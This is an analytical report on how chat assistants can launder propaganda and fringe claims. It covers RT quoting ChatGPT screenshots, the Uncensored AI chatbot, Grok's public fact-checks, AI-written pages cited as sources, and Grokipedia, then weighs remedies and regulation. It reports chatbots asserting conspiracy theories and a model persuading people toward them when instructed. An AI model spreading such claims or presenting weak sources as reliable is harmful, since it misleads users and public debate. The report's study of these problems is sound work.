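The argument is still plausible for other cases. When asked about American military technology for Taiwan, ChatGPT cited Al Mayadeen, a mouthpiece for the Lebanese group Hezbollah, and few people researching Taiwan would otherwise visit that site. A link from an assistant may also look like a recommendation. The harm is limited if only about 1% of visits lead to a click. NPR also found that ordinary search results link to state-controlled outlets at largely similar rates.

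Readers who click a citation can see who is making the claim and how they write, while those who read only the answer get a calmer version, without the strident headline that might have made them suspicious. Siskind acknowledges that answers are often more balanced than their sources and says this masks the threat, which is closer to describing laundering than to arguing against checking links.

Reading the cited page is a poor way to judge an unfamiliar outlet. Professional fact-checkers instead leave the page to find out what independent sources say about it, a practice called lateral reading. Someone who looked up the Northport Courier this way could learn that the hospital had denied the story and that no other outlet had confirmed it, which the Courier itself would be unlikely to report.

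## Is the assistant's answer the end of the chain?

Most answers probably go no further than the person who asked, but people post some of them to settle arguments, and propagandists quote others as if a neutral party had confirmed their story. Websites also publish machine-written text that assistants later find and cite. So a chat assistant can be in the middle of a laundering chain, or even at the start.

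### Answers posted as proof

On 28 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, a Twitter user posted screenshots with the words "ChatGPT says the US overthrew Ukraine's government in 2014". The user added similar text from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. *Russian State Media Uses AI Chatbot Screenshots to Advance False Claims* (Maitland, 2023) reports that within hours the Russian state outlet RT was citing the tweets as evidence of an American-backed coup. Another site ran the headline "ChatGPT Admits The USA 'Overthrew' Ukraine In 2014". By 31 March the thread had 2.6 million views.

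RT already had the story and an audience for it. It could now quote the chatbots as an American source, much as Moscow Radio had been able to quote Dr Seale as a British one. In money-laundering terms this was layering, and the assistant's answer came before the news report instead of after it.

The headline also left out the user's request, which was for an essay on how the United States "has been involved in coups and regime changes throughout history". That wording invites a list of coups. Readers of a screenshot can't tell what else the person asked, whether the image is genuine, or how many attempts it took. The number of attempts matters because answers vary between runs. If an assistant supports a false claim in 5% of its answers, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one to post (1 − 0.95²⁰, assuming the runs are independent). A low average failure rate is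 therefore little protection against people who are looking for a failure.

### The "Uncensored AI" case

Some influencers use a chatbot that rarely requires so much effort. In June 2026 NewsGuard reported on Uncensored AI, a product founded in Omaha in 2023 that promises "unfiltered information". In *Uncensored AI*, a report for Euronews, Thomas and Schumann write that the chatbot claimed that the 2020 US election was rigged, that Israeli agents killed Charlie Kirk and that Donald Trump staged attempts on his own life. No evidence supports these claims. Influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers on X shared screenshots of such answers. When one asked, "Who do you think killed Charlie Kirk?", the chatbot replied that the murder "reeks of a professional hit".

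In its own tests of the chatbot, Euronews mostly got conspiracy theories, often with expletives. The chatbot denied the Holocaust and called the supposed replacement of Europe's population a "documented policy". It sometimes gave a more thoughtful answer to the same question.

This case is weak evidence about ChatGPT or Gemini, which usually reject claims of this kind. Uncensored AI also doesn't sound neutral. If its answers impress people, it is probably because they believe an unrestricted machine will reveal what others hide. Whether the answers do impress people is unknown, since 3.4 million is the number of followers, not the number of people who saw or believed the screenshots.

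### Asking Grok to settle it

On X, formerly Twitter, a user who tags Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's AI company, under a post gets a public reply in the same thread, so others can see the answer without a screenshot. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity's bot to fact-check posts between February and September 2025.

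People make some of these requests as part of an argument. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and classed 12.5% of the prompts as debate, including questions such as "Who is right?" Another 17.8% asked Grok to verify something. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 47,899 verification requests from January and February 2026. The AI model used to categorize them classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question, and spot checks found users tagging Grok to mock the person who wrote the post.

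Grok is a mediocre fact-checker, but professional fact-checkers also often disagree with one another. In the newest version of Renault and colleagues' study, which Wack and Warren cite, Grok's verdicts on 188 posts matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. The gap was wider in an earlier version with 100 posts, at 54.5% for Grok and 64.0% for the fact-checkers. Many posts had no agreed answer, so these figures don't mean that Grok is wrong four times in ten.

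The bots also disagree with each other. On posts that both had rated, Grok and Perplexity agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other false. The people asking Grok were more often Republicans and those asking Perplexity were more often Democrats, so two people on opposite sides of a dispute could each get an answer that supports their view.

Fact-checking is harder during a war. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes users turning to Grok while fake and recycled footage of strikes filled X. Caulfield, the digital literacy expert, told NPR that chatbots usually improve on their first response if the user tells them to look at the evidence and sources again. When a chatbot replies directly in a public thread, people see its first response before anyone has asked it to check again.

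Only 30.4% of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. When one of these vague answers is wrong, readers have no source to check.

But the median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' data got only 44 views and no likes, probably because about 80% of the requests were replies inside existing threads. An answer's reach seems to depend mostly on whether someone with a large following shares it.

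### When machine-written pages come back as sources

Answers and other AI-written text can also return to the assistants. Someone publishes the text, a search engine indexes the page, and an assistant retrieves it for the next person who asks. NewsGuard has identified 3,006 AI-generated news and information sites that could supply such text. One of them rewrote a satirical article about Israel's prime minister and set off a viral hoax about the suicide of his supposed psychiatrist.

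*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) measured how often assistants cite machine-written pages. The researchers put 712 real users' questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which cited 26,266 different pages. They extracted the text of 19,154 pages and ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 3,056 of these pages (16%) as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

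The true figure could be higher or lower. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 that the researchers had generated with recent models, but it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text. If it missed the same share of the AI-written pages among those cited, and flagged no human ones, the true figure would be about 23%. But people may have written some of those 105 articles, in which case the detector's actual miss rate would be lower. If AI wrote none of the pages that the researchers couldn't read, the AI-written share of all cited pages would fall to about 12%. The paper also says at one point that "approximately one in five" sources were AI-generated, which doesn't match its own count.

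Machine-written pages aren't necessarily wrong, and Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check the flagged pages for accuracy. Some were on an American government archive of medical papers and a United Nations climate site. But Pangram also flagged 28 cited pages from factually.co, which calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and says on its homepage that "Accuracy is hard". An assistant that relies on such a page appears to be treating another AI's conclusion as evidence.

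### Grokipedia

The clearest example of one AI's writing becoming another's source is Grokipedia, a Grok-written encyclopedia that Musk launched in October 2025 to rival Wikipedia. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* cites an analysis by the journalist Alexios Mantzarlis, who found that most of the site copies or lightly paraphrases Wikipedia. Its articles on controversial subjects differ more from Wikipedia's, and nearly 22% of them rely on sources that Wikipedia has blacklisted, compared with 2% of Wikipedia's own.

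Grokipedia rarely cites the most notorious sources. *What did Elon change?* (2025) counted 42 citations of the Nazi website Stormfront and 34 of InfoWars across 885,279 articles. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, credits the site with finding details in obscure parts of the internet, though those parts also contain fringe claims.

Chat assistants do cite Grokipedia. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* quotes The Verge's finding that Google's, Microsoft's and Perplexity's products also cite it. Such citations were rare at first. In early 2026, according to Storyboard18, the site accounted for 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, or at most one in 5,000. The marketing-data firm Ahrefs found it in about 8,600 Gemini answers but only two from Perplexity. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026)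 reports that by October, Ahrefs had counted 356,200 AI citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many.

These totals don't separate the controversial articles from the copied ones, so they can't show how many fringe claims got through. When one does, it has passed through two AI systems before anyone reads it, and a link to Grokipedia won't show the reader the blacklisted site behind the claim.

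### How a claim comes to confirm itself

In circular reporting, a claim seems to have independent confirmation, but all the sources trace back to the claim itself. Propagandists arrange this with sister sites that copy one another. Assistants can produce it too, even when nobody plans it.

The Northport Courier's false story about the flu vaccine can come to seem better sourced without anyone having to make up anything more. A parent asks an assistant about the story, reads that "local reports" describe 40 people in hospital, and posts the answer in a neighbourhood group. An AI-written news site turns the post into an article about worried residents. The next person to ask gets an answer based on two pages, which cites "several outlets" instead of "local reports". The Courier can then run a follow-up on the growing coverage.

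Corrections may not follow the same route. If the Courier withdrew its story, the other article would stay online. An AI-written encyclopedia can also lag. Grokipedia stopped processing edits in April 2026, according to a Lawfare investigation quoted by Techdirt. As a result, the investigation found, its page on SpaceX didn't mention the company's stock market listing in June. Monakhova, a reporter for the Russian business site RB.RU, writes that the site began updating again in late September. For about five months, an error on Grokipedia would probably have remained even if a reader had reported it.

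AI-generated text can gain authority even through a record of AI misinformation. *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states that chatbots' citations of Grokipedia have spread misinformation. That summary is labelled "AI generated", and the OECD asks readers not to report it as its official view. An assistant that wrote "according to the OECD" would present an AI-generated summary of news coverage as the finding of an international body.

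### Debunks travel too

Corrections can also spread through assistants, sometimes to people no fact-checker would have reached. Caulfield told NPR about conspiracy theories for which the only debunk was in Turkish, and a chatbot found it and summarised it for him. An ordinary search in English would probably have missed it. More than half of the prompts in Bobek and colleagues' sample were in languages other than English, so many people could benefit.

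Assistants are also faster than the alternatives. On X, volunteers write corrections called Community Notes, but X displays a note only if contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful. In Wack and Warren's main sample, 3.3% of posts had a displayed note. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok, which typically answered in about a minute.

People also need to hear when a doubted claim is true. Of the questioned posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% accurate. X's rules don't allow Community Notes to display a note confirming a post, and professional fact-checkers rarely publish such verdicts. The 51.4% figure depends on Grok's own judgement, but a Perplexity model checked a sample of the claims Grok rated "true" and agreed on 84.2% of those it could resolve.

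Experiments disagree about how much these checks help. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues found that AI fact-checks didn't make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2023). People were less likely to believe true headlines that the AI wrongly labelled false. Renault and colleagues later tested 1,592 Americans and found that AI fact-checks affected the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks did. Reactions to Grok's checks split along party lines when people knew Grok had written them, while reactions to Perplexity's did not.

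Grok's quick answers may be discouraging volunteers from correcting posts on X. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that found volunteers wrote and rated fewer Community Notes after Grok arrived on X than the earlier trend predicted. Other changes at X could explain part of the drop. But if people are asking Grok instead of writing notes, replies that few others see are replacing public corrections attached to posts.

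### Last stage, intermediary or loop?

The typical answer is the last stage of the chain, judging by Grok's 44 views. But the few answers that spread can reach millions of people, and those matter most for laundering. In the documented cases, the assistant is better described as one more intermediary. ChatGPT's essay on coups reached RT through a tweet, and Grokipedia is a link between blacklisted sites and other companies' assistants.

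Calling this a "loop" is a stronger claim, because it requires the answers to generate new sources. Suppose each page containing a claim leads, through assistants' answers, to an average of k new pages that assistants can retrieve. If k is below 1, one original page eventually becomes 1/(1 − k) pages, which is 1.25 if k is 0.2 and 10 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the claim would keep spreading without further help from whoever invented it.

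None of these studies measured k. Allaham and Diakopoulos counted machine-written pages, not pages that repeat what an assistant had said. Researchers could estimate k by planting a harmless invented story, asking assistants about it, posting the answers and watching for new pages that repeat them. Data voids would be the best place to look, since one machine-written page about the Northport vaccine would double the number of sources.

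## What could developers and regulators change, and at what cost?

Developers can change which sources an assistant uses, when it declines to answer, and what it tells readers about a claim's origin. Regulators can require developers to disclose and test those choices. Most proposed remedies have some evidence behind them, but nobody appears to have measured how much any of them reduces readers' belief in fringe claims. The remedies that block the most propaganda are also the most likely to hide a claim that respectable outlets wrongly dismiss.

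### Ranking and excluding sources

A developer can make retrieval favour reliable outlets or exclude certain outlets before the model writes anything. Some of the best evidence for this approach comes from NPR's October 2026 test, in which ChatGPT often cited the anonymous pro-Democratic "local news" sites and Gemini never did. The SMeL Test also suggests that better search results help, since models usually preferred *Britannica* to 4chan when they had both.

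Blocking named sites is easy to evade, since chatbots that stop citing Pravda can pick up its stories from other propaganda sites. A list of banned domains would be even less effective for training data, because most of the Chinese state-directed text that Waight and colleagues found there wasn't from known government or news sites.

A general rule, such as excluding new sites that don't name an owner, is harder to evade but also excludes some honest publishers. Suppose retrieval draws on 50 new propaganda sites and 1,000 honest new ones. A rule that excluded 90% of the propaganda sites and 5% of the honest ones would remove 45 propaganda sites and 50 honest ones. Ranking those sites lower would harm honest publishers less, because an assistant could still use an honest site when it was the only one covering a story. But the assistant could also still use a propaganda site in a data void,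 where there may be no better source.

Ranking works best when people agree on which source has the right answer. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes a banner that sends Claude's users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service, when they ask about voter registration or polling places. Few people would object to that source. But the banner doesn't correct the answer beside it, and there is no equivalent source for a rumour about a dead instructor in Ukraine.

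### Declining, warning and looking again

When a search finds only poor sources, an assistant can decline to say whether a claim is true. OpenAI's o3 almost never did this in the SMeL Test. How readily an assistant should decline depends on the stakes. If a false answer does three times as much harm as a true one does good, the assistant should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%, where the expected good (0.75 × 1) equals the expected harm (0.25 × 3). The assistant would need a realistic estimate of that chance, which models seem to lack when they have just one bad source.

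The calculation also assigns no harm to declining to answer. People who get no answer may go to a search engine, which did worse than the assistants in NPR's July test. An assistant can reduce this risk by withholding only its verdict. It can still discuss the flu vaccine story, say that no reliable outlet has reported it and explain what is odd about the Northport Courier.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* proposes that search engines display a warning when a query falls into a data void and pass the warning on to the assistants that use their results. Some search engines already show such banners, but inconsistently, and little is known about their use in chatbots, according to the paper. Passing the warning to the model seems more promising than showing it to readers, because general notices about AI had little effect in other experiments. The model could then search again or require stronger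 evidence.

Detecting a void is the hard part. A system that counted pages would miss the void around a story that the Pravda network had copied across 150 sites, so it would need to count independent reports instead. It would also flag many true stories in their first hours, when few independent reports exist. If that happened often, readers and models might learn to ignore the warnings.

Developers could also have the model review its own work. Mike Caulfield told NPR that it is "almost always worth doing" to ask a chatbot for a "second whack", in which it looks at the evidence and sources again. This is an expert's experience, not a measured effect. Making the review automatic would take more computing and make users wait longer.

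A review can also spoil a good answer. If a share f of first answers fail, and the review repairs a share r of the failures but spoils a share b of the good answers, the new failure rate is f(1 − r) + (1 − f)b. With a first failure rate of 25%, a review that repaired 40% of failures and spoiled 5% of good answers would bring the rate down to about 19%. If it spoiled more than about 13% of good answers, the failure rate would rise above 25%.

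Reviewing the same pages again probably won't help much in a data void, since in tests by Ashkinaze and colleagues, models' answers often didn't reflect their own ratings of a site. A useful second pass would run new searches about the source, as professional fact-checkers do.

### Giving assistants better material

An assistant can retrieve a fact-check as soon as it is online, and later models can learn from it in training. Wack and others found a benefit from fact-checks in training data, but Full Fact has seen models repeat claims it had already corrected. These findings are compatible if the corrections had not yet reached the models' training data and the assistants didn't retrieve them.

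The volume of propaganda is a problem, but perhaps a smaller one than it looks, because one good fact-check can answer every copy of a story. Full Fact (2026) published more than 750 fact-checks and related pieces in 2025, a tiny fraction of the Pravda network's output. Publishers could also fill some voids in advance, though not those around stories nobody could have anticipated, such as the one about Jepp Hansen. Many of the Pravda links in the April 2025 study came from questions about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, and a reputable outlet could explain what such laboratories do before the next rumour about them.

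The other way to improve the supply is to pay publishers, so that they don't block AI companies' crawlers. The main cost is concentration. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, describes research by IPPR, a British think tank, which put 100 news questions to four AI products in late 2025 and analysed more than 2,500 links. On average, 34% of each product's links to news outlets went to a single brand:

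| Product | Most-cited news outlet | Share of news links |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% |
| Gemini | *The Guardian* | 37% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% |
| ChatGPT | *The Guardian* | 27% |

OpenAI pays *The Guardian* for the use of its journalism, which may help to explain why ChatGPT cites it so often. But the newspaper's share was even larger in Gemini, so that deal can't be the whole explanation. IPPR warns that if licensed publications get more prominence, small and local outlets will lose out because they are less likely to get deals. Those outlets are often best placed to check a local rumour. IPPR suggests a taskforce to help publishers license their work collectively.

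Giving publishers more control without paying them could make data voids worse. In January 2026 Britain's competition regulator proposed letting publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews without affecting their place in Google's ordinary results. It planned to wait 12 months before deciding whether to act on payment. If reputable news sites opt out as readily as they already block AI crawlers, the summaries will have less good reporting to draw on. That risk strengthens the case for settling payment at the same time, but it doesn't justify denying publishers the choice.

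### What developers say they do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources". On disputed subjects, models should give each view attention in proportion to how widely accepted and well supported it is. Where no valid opposing view exists, they should avoid "false neutrality". These rules would forbid the "reports conflict" answer about the flu vaccine. OpenAI also tells models that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is "itself a form of agenda".

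The October 2025 text was still current on the main point in July 2026, when OpenAI quoted its sentence about reliable sources to NPR. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on 18 August that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Auditors' leading questions contain such premises, but NPR ran its test a month before the update, so its results can't show whether the change helped.

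ChatGPT traced the figures for a Taiwanese petition to Chinese state media, in line with the Spec, but three months later it recommended a congressional candidate, relying on the Kalamazoo Beacon. Under the Spec's passage on objectivity, models should prefer reliable sources, but the passage has no guidance on how to recognise them. Without that guidance, a model can treat an outlet like the Beacon as reliable.

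Under the Spec, objectivity is also a default that other companies can change when they build products on OpenAI's models. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know this. ChatGPT itself is supposed to be protected from such customisation. Assistants built on the same model can therefore differ in how neutral they are.

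Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is stricter about misleading answers. It says Claude should not create false impressions, even through "technically true statements" or selective emphasis, which would rule out attributing the laboratory theory of AIDS to "some researchers". Claude should present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The document calls giving vague answers to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice", and says Claude should never assume that an unhelpful answer is safe. Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even where official scientific or government bodies disagree. That could protect a well-founded minority view, or make it easier for the model to reason its way to a bad one.

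Claude had the lowest rate of false claims in NewsGuard's August 2025 test, but it cited Pravda in FDD's audit, and it raised belief in conspiracy theories more than any other model listed when Costello and colleagues told it to argue for them. The last two results seem inconsistent with Anthropic's policy, which says that companies building on Claude cannot instruct it to "provide false information that could deceive the user". Claude may have argued for the conspiracy theories mostly with true but selective facts, but the policy also forbids misleading people that way.

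Other companies have described measures that address only part of the problem. Meta told NPR it builds in protections at every stage, including filtered training data and safety-focused training. Those two measures might not have stopped Meta AI from attributing a fake video to *Le Point* if the mistake began with what it found on the web. Microsoft said it encourages users to review sources, but few people do. It is also testing browser plugins that let people turn off its AI summaries, and DuckDuckGo already lets users opt out of its own.

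Outsiders can test a model against its developer's published policies, but the policies themselves don't show that the model follows them. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, discusses how companies could publish evidence of compliance. It cautions that companies may not follow their intended processes and that outsiders could find the results hard to interpret. For fringe claims, developers could usefully disclose how often an assistant cites a source they consider unreliable, and how often it tells the reader so.

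### What the law requires, and what it might

The European Union has gone furthest. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the main EU law on online platforms. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search function, submit to independent audits, report on its practices and give access to data. The function has 159.1 million users in the EU, and the threshold for designation is 45 million a month. *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, puts the compliance deadline in January 2027, so in early December 2026 these duties do not yet fully apply. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*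 (2026) reports that breaches can bring fines of up to 6% of global revenue and that X's Grok is already under investigation.

It is unclear how far the duties reach, because ChatGPT can also answer without searching the web. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) quotes the Commission's description of ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web". If the duties cover only answers that involve a search, they might not apply to a fringe claim the model learned in training, though the reader would see no difference.

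The DSA requires the largest services to assess risks in areas such as elections and public health and to take reasonable steps against them, though it doesn't make false claims illegal. Its data access rules may be the most valuable part for this subject, because researchers could use them to find out how often people ask assistants about fringe claims. But a company facing a large fine could become too cautious and drop contested sources that it would otherwise have cited with an explanation.

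EU sanctions are blunter. Since March 2022 they have prohibited companies from broadcasting, or helping to broadcast, content from RT and Sputnik, including over the internet, and the EU has since added other Russian outlets. The ban predates ChatGPT and doesn't mention chat assistants. Reproducing or linking to an RT article looks closer to distribution than paraphrasing it without a link, although the paraphrase hides the source more completely. If companies respond by removing the links and keeping the claims, the sanctions will encourage laundering. ISD's 2025 audit in several EU languages showed that assistants have not kept Russian state sources out of their answers.

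Britain has no equivalent duties, only proposals. Full Fact points out that existing regulation focuses on content that is illegal or harmful to children. It wants the government to make providers of widely used AI systems assess the risks they pose to elections and public debate. It also wants the government to require that answers cite sources where possible, flag incomplete or contested information, and explain how the system produced them. Full Fact also recommends durable labels on AI-generated content, which could help assistants recognise machine-written pages. In some experiments, however, such labels made people less likely to believe accurate material.

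Full Fact also wants large services to make good public-interest information more prominent during elections and crises. It would limit this to periods defined in advance by public criteria, and hold companies accountable for how they choose the sources. These conditions are a sensible safeguard against a permanent list of approved outlets, but a rumour can cause harm before anyone declares a crisis.

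IPPR's main proposal for readers is a standard "nutrition label" for AI news, which would explain how a product selects its sources and give users more choice. Because the label describes the whole product, it might show that an assistant favours publishers with licensing deals, but not that a particular claim about the flu vaccine came from an anonymous website. Full Fact's requirement for individual answers comes closer to showing that, if companies say who is behind a source as well as naming it.

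### Who decides what is fringe?

Nearly all of these remedies require someone to judge which sources deserve trust, and there is no obvious candidate. In a YouGov poll of 2,175 British adults for Full Fact in March 2026, more people distrusted than trusted almost every institution they were asked about as a source of accurate information. The only exception was government department websites, and governments are hardly neutral when judging claims about themselves.

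Experts disagree too. The professional fact-checkers in Renault and colleagues' study did, and FDD's classification of Al Jazeera is contested. Automating the judgement doesn't remove the disagreement. In *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic checked its Claude-based graders by having GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts for even-handedness. The graders differed most on Llama 4's responses, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite, neutral response that hadn't done what the user asked.

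Political pressure makes the choice harder. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign group, complains in *Anthropic debuts AI constitution chatbot* (2026) that Anthropic tells Claude to be sceptical of unreliable websites but does little to explain how Claude identifies them. The complaint is fair, despite the group's political interest. In July 2025, President Trump barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (Fortune, 2025). A company could therefore lose American government contracts because of source rankings that help it satisfy European regulators.

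The objection is most serious when the consensus is premature. The US National Academies observe that what counts as misinformation about science can change as evidence accumulates. The origin of COVID-19 is a well-known example. In February 2020 a group of scientists published a letter in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, condemning as conspiracy theories any suggestion that the virus did not have a natural origin. The letter did not disclose that its organiser, Peter Daszak, ran a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that called the virus man-made.

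Three months later, 18 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that an accidental laboratory release and a natural origin were both still viable. Facebook ended its ban that month, and the fact-checker PolitiFact withdrew a 2020 verdict that called a claim about an engineered virus ridiculous. In January 2025 the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely, though with low confidence, while many virologists still favoured an animal source. Nobody had proved the laboratory theory, but serious people were now debating a claim that platforms had once deleted.

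Chat assistants weren't yet in wide use in 2020, but we can work out roughly how they would have treated the theory under each remedy.

| Remedy | In 2020 | After May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking sources | Puts the *Lancet* letter near the top | Changes as leading journals and newspapers do |
| Excluding sources | Removes baseless bioweapon stories, but also documents that amateurs found and posted on Twitter | Admits those documents only once a larger outlet reports them |
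| Declining to answer | Avoids a premature verdict, but may leave out useful evidence | The same |
| Data-void warning | Probably doesn't appear, because coverage was plentiful | The same |
| Second pass | May notice that evidence against an engineered virus doesn't rule out an accident | More likely to notice, with better reporting to read |
| Fact-checks in training data | Teach the model that the theory is false | May keep doing so until the company retrains the model |
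| Paying for journalism | Supplies mostly dismissive coverage | Supplies the reporting that reopened the question |

Ranking and fact-checks, two of the most useful remedies against the Pravda network, would have done worst here because they pass on the judgement of respected institutions, including their mistakes. But both would have been right about the claim that someone had released the virus as a weapon, which never gained comparable support. Much of the trouble in 2020 came from treating an accident, an engineered virus and a weapon as one theory. An assistant that treated them separately could have rejected the weapon claim without dismissing the possibility of an accident.

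Supporters of source labels can reply that telling readers about a source is different from suppressing it. An assistant can write that the Northport Courier is a month old and names no owner without deciding whether the vaccine story is true. The reader can check both facts, and the site can dispute them. If the story later proves correct, the label will still be accurate. A label would also have helped readers of the *Lancet* letter, who needed to know about Daszak's connection to Wuhan. Labels are therefore fairest when an assistant applies them to respected sources as well as obscure ones.

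The distinction is less clear in a chat assistant than on a page of links. A search engine can push a site down to the tenth result, where a determined reader will still find it. An assistant writing three paragraphs always has to leave most sources out. Choosing which facts to put on a label also takes judgement. "Funded by the Qatari government" is accurate for Al Jazeera, but it would mislead if the assistant never mentioned who funds other broadcasters.

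A developer could meet some of these objections by publishing its criteria, applying them to every outlet and letting publishers appeal. But propagandists would read the criteria too, and some are easy to meet, such as having a respectable name or an "About us" page. A named owner whom others can identify, or a long record of published corrections, is harder to fake, but an honest new local paper may also lack a long record of corrections.
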